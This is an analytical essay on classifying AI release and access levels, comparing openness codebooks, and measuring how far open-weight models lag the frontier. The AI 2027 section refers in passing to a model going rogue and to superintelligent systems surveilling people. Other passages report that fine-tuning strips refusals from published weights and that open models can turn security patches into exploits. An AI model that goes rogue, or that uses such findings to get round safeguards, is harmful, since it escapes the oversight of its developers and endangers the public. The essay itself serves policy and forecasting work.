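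| Unranked pair | Less control left to the developer | More kinds of research possible | More people admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public querying or approved fine-tuning | Undecided | Approved fine-tuning | Public querying |
| Public querying or approved weights | Approved weights | Approved weights | Public querying |
| Public fine-tuning or approved weights | Approved weights | Approved weights | Public fine-tuning |

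Control depends mostly on whether the developer can reverse a decision to grant access. Approved users can let others past any access restriction, and Solaiman mentions sharing screens and passwords as well as sending the weights to somebody else. A developer who discovers a shared password can close the account but can't recall weights, so releasing weights to even a few people gives up more control than letting everyone query or fine-tune the model through a service.

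The criterion does not clearly rank public querying against approved fine-tuning. Approved customers are few and known to the developer, but their fine-tuning may have removed the model's safeguards, which remain in place for the many, mostly unknown members of the public. Someone who cares about control could therefore choose ranking C or ranking E.

If openness means the range of experiments that some outsider can run, comparing the powers each level grants is enough to order every pair of levels, which gives ranking E. This assumes that the developer approves the right people. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects researchers by priority field may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. A crowd with access only through a web page can find flaws that a dozen experts with the weights overlook, as the public did with Meta's Galactica. If openness is measured by the number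 of flaws found instead of the kinds of experiment possible, public querying might well rank higher.

Ranking releases by how many people are admitted gives ranking A, which reverses ranking E on all three pairs. An economist asking how many firms could adopt strong AI and a security analyst asking whether dangerous capabilities could spread with no way to recall them may both use the word "open" but rank the same releases in opposite orders. Scenario writers can use either ranking, but they need to say which question they are using it to answer.

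### Five models in two codebooks

Organisations that catalogue models have to record an access level for every model, so they can't leave any pair of levels unranked. Their coding rules show which attributes they kept.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses six labels for how the public can access a model. Three are for downloadable weights: unrestricted, restricted use, and non-commercial. "API access" means that the public can use the model only through an API and possibly a hosted service. "Hosted access (no API)" means that the public can use it only through a hosted service, and "Unreleased" means that the public cannot use it at all. Epoch AI records the label as a categorical field, which is a nominal scale in Stevens's terms, so it does not claim that the six form a ranking. It records access to the training code separately.

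Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, instead gives models a score. Its *Openness Index Methodology* awards up to 6 points for model availability and up to 12 for model transparency. Availability is the sum of an access score and a licence score, each from 0 to 3. The access score is 0 if the model is closed and has no public API, 1 if its API hides some of the output, 2 if its API shows all of it, and 3 if the weights can be downloaded. The hidden output is typically reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working towards its answer. The licence score is 0 if the weights are closed or commercial use is banned, 1 if commercial users must credit the developer, 2 if they need not but other limits may apply, and 3 if there are no meaningful limits.

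The scoring guide that Artificial Analysis published in 2025 names example models for each score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives labels for many of the same models, with data up to December 2025. Five of them compare as follows:

| Model | Epoch AI label | Artificial Analysis: access | Licence | Availability (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | API access | 1 | 0 | 1 |
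| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | API access | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Open weights (restricted use) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Open weights (restricted use) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open weights (unrestricted) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If Epoch AI's labels are read as a ranking, both codebooks place the two closed models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, below the three open-weight ones. Epoch AI gives the closed models the same label because customers reach both through an API. Artificial Analysis separates them because, when it scored them, GPT-5.1's API hid the raw reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5's showed it. Reasoning text is useful to outsiders. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page advertises full access to that model's reasoning as a help with debugging and a reason to trust its answers. But a provider can start or stop hiding the reasoning without changing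 anything else about the release, so a model can move on Artificial Analysis's scale while its position on Solaiman's gradient stays the same.

Llama 4 and Kimi K2 are coded the same way in both codebooks, although their licences differ. According to InfoQ (2025), Kimi K2's licence requires a product to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently once it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Very few users of the model will ever have to do this. Meta's licence for Llama 2, which Artificial Analysis scores the same as the one for Llama 4, required the largest companies to ask for permission. Crediting a supplier is a much lighter burden than asking a competitor for consent, but neither codebook includes this distinction.

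Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis would classify a licence differently if it required no credit but banned certain commercial uses. Epoch AI would still class it as restricted use, while Artificial Analysis would score it 2, one point more than Kimi K2. Licences themselves are therefore only partially ordered, because a duty to give credit and a limit on use are separate burdens. Artificial Analysis ranks them by giving priority to credit.

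Both codebooks give gpt-oss-120b their highest rating for availability, but on transparency Artificial Analysis gives it 0 for disclosing the data used in initial training and 0 for disclosing the data used in later adjustments. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry uses a third codebook with a stricter licence criterion. It requires approved open-source licences to cover the whole project, including all data sources and the training code, so a permissive licence on the weights, which satisfies the other two codebooks, is not enough.

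Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also differ on other models. Epoch AI labels Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro "Hosted access (no API)" and Google's older PaLM "Unreleased". Artificial Analysis gives 0 for access to any closed model without a public API, so the two models would tie under its rule, although the public could use only one of them. Epoch AI's labels make finer distinctions among models without a public API, while Artificial Analysis makes finer distinctions between APIs. Epoch AI calls Meta's first Llama model open weights (non-commercial), but Artificial Analysis gives it 0 for its licence, the same as GPT-5.1, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI can get on any terms. The difference over DeepSeek-V3.2 is only a gap in Epoch AI's data, which lists the model's accessibility as unknown, while Artificial Analysis counts it as open-weight.

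Neither codebook has a category for gated access or for fine-tuning through an API. Both sets of definitions refer to what the public can do, so a model that only approved customers can call through an API would be "Unreleased" in one and score 0 for access in the other. Mythos 5.2 would therefore share a category with models that have never been available outside the laboratory.

Artificial Analysis gets a complete ranking by adding scores for availability and transparency, with the odd result that a model with closed weights can outscore one with open weights. Closed models score at most 2 for availability and open models at least 3, but transparency is worth twice as much as availability in the overall index. A developer that kept the weights private, offered an API that showed all output, and published all its data and methods on free terms would get 2 + 12 = 14 points out of 18, or 78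 on the index's scale of 0 to 100. A developer that published the weights under the freest licence and disclosed nothing else would get 6 points, or 33. No model in the scoring guide is like the first of these.

In November 2026 the leading models on the index, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 89. Artificial Analysis gives Olmo 3 full marks for availability, for disclosure of its data and for its methods. It loses two points only because users of its training data must credit the source. Removing that requirement would raise the score by twice as much as making GPT-5.1's reasoning visible. These weights are value judgements. Artificial Analysis publishes the score for each component alongside the total, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.

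### Release without usable access

All of these schemes classify what a developer releases. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from usable access and propose three axes to describe the gap. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, tools and the skill they require, as well as licences and eligibility rules. Utility covers whether the model can do what the user needs once it runs, such as handle their language, accept images or take a long enough document.

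To test the idea, they compared four models from the top of a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025, two with public weights and two without.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Withheld | Withheld |
| Processors needed to host it | 12 Nvidia H100s | 8 Nvidia H200s | Provider supplies them | Provider supplies them |
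| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Who offers an API | Third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties |
| Fine-tuning possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | More than 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

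The open-weight models differ from the closed ones in few of these rows. Output from Llama, which is open-weight, cost more than fourteen times as much as output from DeepSeek v3, the other open-weight model, and slightly more than output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closed. The two open-weight models also had the shortest and the longest lists of languages. All four models could be fine-tuned in some way and came with customised licences.

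Many people use even an open-weight model through somebody else's API because the hardware to run it is expensive. Eight H200 processors cost about $256,000, not including the servers that house them. At DeepSeek's prices, the same money would have bought roughly 233 billion tokens of output.

Solaiman's May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025), made this case with two examples. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT, a closed system that takes no technical skill to use, to work on his plans. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 405B, but the model was too expensive for many researchers to use in any meaningful way. The same cost would have deterred some people with harmful intentions.

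The partial order puts public weights above public querying, whichever of its five rankings is used as the criterion. Yet more people could actually use ChatGPT than Llama 405B. If practical use is what matters, the objection can reverse pairs that the partial order seemed to settle, which is a bigger problem than leaving some pairs unranked.

The comparison is narrow. Solaiman and colleagues chose four of the best-performing models of the time, which are the ones hosting companies have most reason to serve. An obscure open-weight model with no host and poor documentation would have looked much less like GPT-4. The prices are also well out of date. But the sample is enough to support their point that people can't tell what a model costs to use or whom it serves just from knowing whether its weights are public.

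### What a defender of the gradient can answer

The gradient can reasonably be defended as a label for releases. Release is a decision that a developer makes on a given day and that a regulator can require or forbid, while usable access also depends on chip prices, hosting companies and the skill of users. Solaiman and colleagues describe release as the initial conditions. A gradient that included everything downstream would be harder to apply, and a model's level would change whenever the price of processors did. This defence helps less if scenario writers want to know who can use strong AI in 2030, because that depends on the downstream factors too.

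Barriers to using published weights can fall without the developer's help. InfoQ reports that Awni Hannun got Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters, to run well on two Apple M3 Ultra machines, without a data centre. The programmer Simon Willison describes a technique for models that use only some of their weights for each token, in which the computer reads those weights from disk as needed instead of holding the whole model in memory. Dan Woods used it to run a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in 48 gigabytes of memory, although the complete model would take up nearly 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Reading from disk is slow, so this suits an experimenter better than a business with many customers.

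Businesses can use open-weight models through hosting companies, which compete on price. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three leading open-weight models offered intelligence comparable to leading proprietary models at between half and one-sixth of the price. Outsiders can make published models cheaper to use, but they can't release weights that a developer has withheld. In that sense the release level sets an upper limit on usable access, and actual access may move towards that limit over time. This argument is strongest for resourcing and interfaces. It is weaker for languages, because outsiders need suitable data to add a language by fine-tuning, and many languages have little.

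The ChatGPT example also compares different models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that the public can already query, nobody loses access and some people gain more. For the same model, public weights are therefore at least as open as public querying, as long as the service keeps running. OpenAI does not offer its gpt-oss models in ChatGPT or through its own API, so people who can't run them depend on other companies to host them. Other companies do host gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single H100, so the gap is minor in this case, but it would be significant for a very large model that no one found profitable to host.

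Finally, the defender can give up some generality. The three unranked pairs all set approved users against the public. If scenario writers consider only what the public can do, those pairs drop out, and all five rankings put querying, fine-tuning and holding the weights in the same order. Licences can still break that order. A company may pay to build a product on GPT-5.1, but it couldn't lawfully build one on the first Llama model, whose weights were licensed only for non-commercial use, so the API offers that company more than the weights do. Counting only weights that come with commercial rights fixes this, but research-only releases then have to be classified separately.

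## From labels on models to a state of the world

The levels form an order if we consider only what the public can do, but each label still describes a single model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) documents a dataset of more than two thousand models, and models at every level exist side by side. A scenario writer needs a rule that turns these labels into one state. The state could be the level of the best model, the most open level at which near-frontier capability is available, or the share of models at each level. The writer could instead record each level's lag, which is the time by which it trails the frontier.

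### The single best model

The simplest rule is to use the access level of the world's most capable model as the state of the world. Epoch AI measures capability mainly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Anyone can call Fable 5.2 through an API, so under this rule the state of the world in mid-November was API access.

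But the gated Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer safeguards, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes. If Mythos counts as the better model because it refuses fewer tasks, the state changes to gated access, although nobody's access has changed. The state also depends on the field. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in the same month OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. A scenario about cyberattacks could therefore start from a different state than one about office work.

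A bigger problem is that the rule ignores every model except the best one. In two hypothetical worlds, the best model scores 100 and is available only through an API. The best downloadable model scores 99 in the first world and 60 in the second, yet the rule puts both worlds in the same state. If the downloadable model in the first world then gains two points, the state changes from API access to downloadable weights, although users would hardly notice. The rule works for determining who can use the very best model, but it is a poor guide to how widely strong AI has spread.

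### The most open level near the frontier

A second rule is to use the most open level at which any model close to the frontier is available. This suits questions about misuse, since one set of published weights is enough for anyone with the hardware to misuse the model. The writer must decide how close to the frontier a model has to be to count.

The state assigned to the world can depend on the threshold for "near". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November the gap was 18 points, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47. The state therefore moved from downloadable weights to API access in under three months if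 "near" means within five points, but did not change if it means within 20.

Some of that movement came from a change in the index itself. Artificial Analysis revised it during the autumn, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks. Anyone who applies a points threshold to two dates should first rescore the older models on the newer index.

Even at one date, whether a model is "near" the frontier can depend on the task. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A bank could reasonably conclude from that result that frontier capability was free to download, but an analyst using the general index would have disagreed.

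The rule's result also depends on whether a writer counts all released models or only those that users can run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it requires at least 64 accelerators. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most of those who have it can't run it. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 below. With a five-point threshold, a writer who asked what one server can run would have chosen API access even in September.

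### The share of models at each level

Shares are based on many models, so one release cannot change the state by itself. But the shares differ greatly depending on the denominator.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, ranked the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis index as of 1 September 2026. The first four were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also counted usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux Foundation, notes that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Although the two figures cover different periods, cheap models can easily have a large share of tokens and a small share of revenue.

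Epoch AI's dataset provides three more denominators. Its "notable" models meet notability criteria, its "frontier" models were among the top ten by training computation when they came out, and its "large-scale" models took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A large-scale model can be far from the frontier. The word "notable" in a scenario variable therefore needs a definition as much as "open" does.

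Shares can also move without any change in access to strong AI. Publishing ten small variants of an old model raises the open share, while publishing a single near-frontier model barely affects it. The second release matters far more to someone worried about misuse. Shares are more useful for questions about the market, such as how much customers depend on a few providers.

### A list of lags

The last option is to record how far each level trails the frontier in time. Let *B*ₗ(*t*) be the best capability score available at level *l* on date *t*, and let *F*(*s*) be the first date on which any model scored at least *s*. The lag of level *l* on date *t* is then

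lagₗ(*t*) = *t* − *F*(*B*ₗ(*t*)).

Suppose that on 1 June 2026 a company publishes an open-weight model that equals the score Claude Opus 4.6 set on 5 February 2026. Suppose also that no model had reached that score before Opus 4.6, and that no other open-weight model scores higher. Open-weight models then lag by 116 days, the time between the two dates.

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 10 July it is 155 days. If another company releases an open-weight model that day and it matches a score first reached on 23 April, the lag falls to 78 days. The measured lag will therefore be shorter on the day of a release than just before the next one, even if open developers are keeping a steady pace.

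The formula needs one correction, for the level that includes the world's best model. It gives that level a lag equal to the time since the model came out, but the lag should be zero because no better model exists.

If every model also counts at the levels below its own, lags can never shrink as access becomes more open. If anyone can download a model, somebody can also offer it through an API, so the best score available through an API is at least as high as the best score among downloadable models. Suppose a writer uses five public levels, from hosted access to fully open, and sorts each lag into one of three bands. Of the 3⁵ = 243 conceivable lists of lags, only 21 have lags that never shrink. The near-frontier rule is a less detailed version of this list, with a single threshold in place of the three bands, which leaves six possible states.

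The detail also has limits. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, taken at each model's release, and warns that it measures the gap at a given level of capability, not the distance to the absolute frontier. When Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record from 169 to 174, no earlier date changed, so the lag of open weights grew by one day, as it would have anyway, but their distance from the best model grew by five points.

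The significance of a lag of a few months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months at the frontier and open models are *g* months behind, frontier models can handle tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as those open models can handle. Mozilla estimates *g* at 4.4 months and *d* at 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If the frontier's time horizon doubled every three months, the same lag would give a ratio of about 2.8.

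### How far behind open-weight models are

The estimates published in 2026 mostly concern downloadable weights. Epoch AI's general estimate, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), is that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points between 1 January and 28 May. To measure the lag, Edwards and Emberson took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far on each day and counted back to the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better.

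"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model could therefore score lower in 94 of 100 resamples and still count as level. When they required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The uncertainty in the scores is considerable. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 153.7, with a range of 150.9 to 161.2.

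Two later estimates cover only cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of models that performed alike. On 70 short tasks that test specific skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model may get stuck either because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't carry out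 a long plan.

In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which measured the length of security tasks that models could complete.

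*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model was less far behind in cybersecurity than in general. This makes it doubtful that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. The dates below are counted back from GLM-5.2's release on 16 June 2026.

| Yardstick | Closed model with similar results | Its release | Lag in days |
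|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 131 |
| Cyber capabilities (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 |

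The longest lag is about twice the shortest, even though both are for the same model on the same day. The lag would be even shorter by Z.ai's own account, which placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, and Opus 4.8.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the spread. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 effectively tied on a public set of graduate-level science questions, with 91.4% and 90.9%. On CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and Opus 4.8 got 60.7%. Edwards and Emberson suspect that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds generally, Epoch AI's figure of four months is too low.

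Other errors instead make open-weight models look worse than they are. People who want to keep a private test secret often run these models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running them on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

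The timing of the estimates also matters. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its July result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat them. If open-weight models in mid-October matched a score the frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, that score dates from roughly March or April. This is consistent with open-weight models having caught up with the frontier as it stood before the jumps but not after them. But Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the difference between their figures can't be read as a trend. The same caution applies to the newest measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

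For a scenario variable, it seems safest to treat the lag of open weights in 2026 as between three and seven months, and to avoid thresholds inside that range. A boundary at five months would make the state depend on the choice of benchmark.

### Unreleased models

All these estimates can count only the closed models that somebody has tested. Companies do not always release their most capable models, and Edwards and Emberson include only models with enough public benchmark results for a score. For example, Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased" and has no ECI score for it.

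This omission biases every lag downwards. *F*(*s*) is the earliest date on which any model reached a score, so including more models can make that date earlier but never later. If a laboratory in the invented example had privately reached the same score on 20 December 2025, the true lag on 1 June would be 163 days, not 116. If no unreleased model had reached that score before Opus 4.6, the lag would still be 116 days.

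This affects API access most. Most of the closed models with public scores are already available through an API, so the measured lag of API access will usually be zero or close to it, even though the public actually waits longer. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and released Fable 5 to everyone in June. If the two were equally capable, public API access was about two months behind gated access, and further behind whatever Anthropic was using internally.

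Government testers have a little more access. CAISI was able to include the gated model Mythos Preview in a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, the best of the public models tested, and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by nearly twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5. Scenarios concerned with what the leading companies can do in private therefore need a separate entry for the fully closed level, which writers will have to estimate.

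### Open models in *AI 2027*

This effort is worthwhile only if a level that trails the frontier still affects the world. Some of the best-known AI scenarios assume it hardly does. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a race in which a leading American company and its Chinese rival build superintelligent systems within a few years. Open models play no part in either of its two branches, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down.

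Andrew Dickson complained about this in an essay later that year. He pointed out that *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" once, for something activists are talking about, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* mentions open models only a few times in passing. Capable open models already existed and some companies were committed to releasing more, so Dickson wanted the scenarios either to include them, though not necessarily as the main story, or to explain why they would disappear.

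He gave three reasons why open models matter even if they lag. Their risks are harder to mitigate, because no developer can monitor or withdraw the models. More kinds of actors can use them, including states such as North Korea that may never train a frontier model but have the soldiers, hackers and computers to use an open one. And a slowdown at the frontier might make some of the dangers worse, since the world would wait longer for superintelligent systems that could help police misuse of weaker ones.

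Kokotajlo answered in the comments that he expected no engineered super-viruses before the end of 2027, because open-weight models would not be good enough to make one unaided and few groups want to make one anyway. He called the number of such groups a crux, and said he would be much more concerned if there were evidence of, say, ten groups that wanted to do it and lacked only the know-how.

Dickson then pressed him on the later years of the scenario. In February 2028, a system called Safer-3 can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Such organisms could destroy the biosphere. Dickson argued that with a one-year lag, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. He also asked why a model going rogue in 2027 would be terrifying, but an equally capable model that people could run without safeguards a year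 later would not be worth mentioning.

Kokotajlo replied that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as capable as the scenario's February 2027 model, though he did not think this was guaranteed, given the obvious risks. By then, however, he expected large numbers of superintelligences to be working in the economy and the military. Their surveillance would probably catch a terrorist group, and if it didn't, the superintelligences would know how to stop mirror life or at least limit the damage. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is long enough to make the lagging models irrelevant. He added that he was not confident, and that he and his co-authors had thought about the question only a little and had limited space.

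Dickson and Kokotajlo differ over what makes a model dangerous, but hardly at all over the lag. Dickson assumed a lag of about a year, and Kokotajlo was willing to argue on that basis. Dickson thinks the danger depends on what the model can do, so a model that can help someone build a pathogen is dangerous whatever else exists. Kokotajlo thinks it depends on what the model can do compared with the systems on the other side. He also assumes that the people who have those systems will use them for defence in time.

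Under the formula for time horizons, the gap that a given lag produces depends heavily on the pace of progress. If horizons double every four months, a year's lag means that frontier models handle tasks eight times as long as open models do. If they double every month, the ratio is 4,096. A gap of 4,096 could plausibly leave open models with little influence, but a gap of eight would not obviously do so. When Dickson asked for research supporting the claim that open models would be irrelevant, Kokotajlo referred him to the forecasts of rapid progress behind *AI 2027*. That reply is consistent with Kokotajlo's scenario, but it gives little reason to leave open models out of a scenario with slower progress.

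The lags measured since then are mostly shorter than the one they discussed. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the public would have a model as capable as Safer-3 between June and September 2028. The harm Dickson fears would come sooner, and the defenders Kokotajlo has in mind would have less time. AISI calls this lag "preparation time", the period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

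Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that a head start does not automatically protect people. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The demonstration took place offline in a controlled environment, and Bogaart and colleagues add that the method did not succeed against Chrome. OpenAI's gated GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Defenders therefore have the better model, but each fix they publish can help an attacker with a weaker model until users install the fix.

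This supports Dickson for the present, when a model about six months behind the frontier can already do damage. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo, whose argument is about a world with superintelligent defenders. That argument is weakest in a slowdown. If the leading companies stop advancing while others continue to publish weights, open models catch up, and the defenders Kokotajlo relies on arrive later or not at all.

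## How access changes over time

Dickson's worry depends on laboratories continuing to publish weights, which Kokotajlo thought possible but not guaranteed. The lags measured in 2026 come from a period when several developers published theirs. To project those lags into the future, scenario writers need to know how access could change and what would cause the changes.

### Staged release

The best-known staged release is GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email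 or automate abuse on social media.

OpenAI released the smaller versions first so that it could use what it learned from each one when deciding about the next. Meanwhile, four research partners could study the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. In May OpenAI also published text samples from all four sizes, which let outsiders train software to detect the largest model's writing before they could download the model.

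During those months OpenAI monitored public forums. It found some discussion of misuse, a few explicit plans, and no sign that the people involved had the skill to carry them out. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concede that such monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe. The evidence therefore suggests only that unskilled people were not rushing to misuse the smaller versions.

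The delay also gave OpenAI only limited control, because students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy in Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest version could no longer keep its abilities from motivated people.

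Stability AI instead staged the release of Stable Diffusion by access level in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so the hosted stage ended before it could have produced much evidence. OpenAI also staged its image generator DALL·E 2 by access level, and moved from hosted access to an API after seven months without incident.

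Mistral, a French AI company, offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it published them on 29 October, 23 days after the preview began. Mistral concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove those refusals by fine-tuning.

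Mistral promised the weights before outsiders had used the preview. A preview can still reveal faults in time for the developer to fix them, but it provides little protection if the developer has already committed to the next step.

In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab adopted a policy of choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Its intermediate options include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The company considers what the model can do, including without its guardrails, and how well prepared the rest of the world is, for instance whether organisations can patch their systems in time. Preparedness can improve while the model stays the same, so the company may later publish a model that it holds back today.

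Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

That standard has a weakness if many developers adopt it. If each considers a two-point gain over the best open-weight model too small to matter, then after ten such releases the best open-weight model is 20 points stronger, although nobody has judged a 20-point gain to be safe. Thinking Machines Lab partly anticipates this. It regards a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities as important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling made existing harmful capabilities easier to use. But each release still raises the baseline for the next comparison.

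### Why published weights are permanent

The baseline cannot fall, because developers cannot recall published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually went offline, but copies still circulate. For anyone concerned about misuse, a catalogue of the models people can obtain is therefore more useful than a catalogue of what developers currently offer, which would list Stable Diffusion 1.5 as withdrawn.

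Hosted and API access, by contrast, can end abruptly. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later reversed its decision.

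The difference affects the lags because the best capability score available through an API can fall, while the best score among downloadable models can only rise or stay the same. If Fable 5 was the strongest model on public sale that June, the best API score fell.

Open-weight models provide a minimum level of API access as long as somebody hosts them, but their licences can restrict hosting. Mistral Large 4's licence, for example, allows commercial use and further training, but anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.

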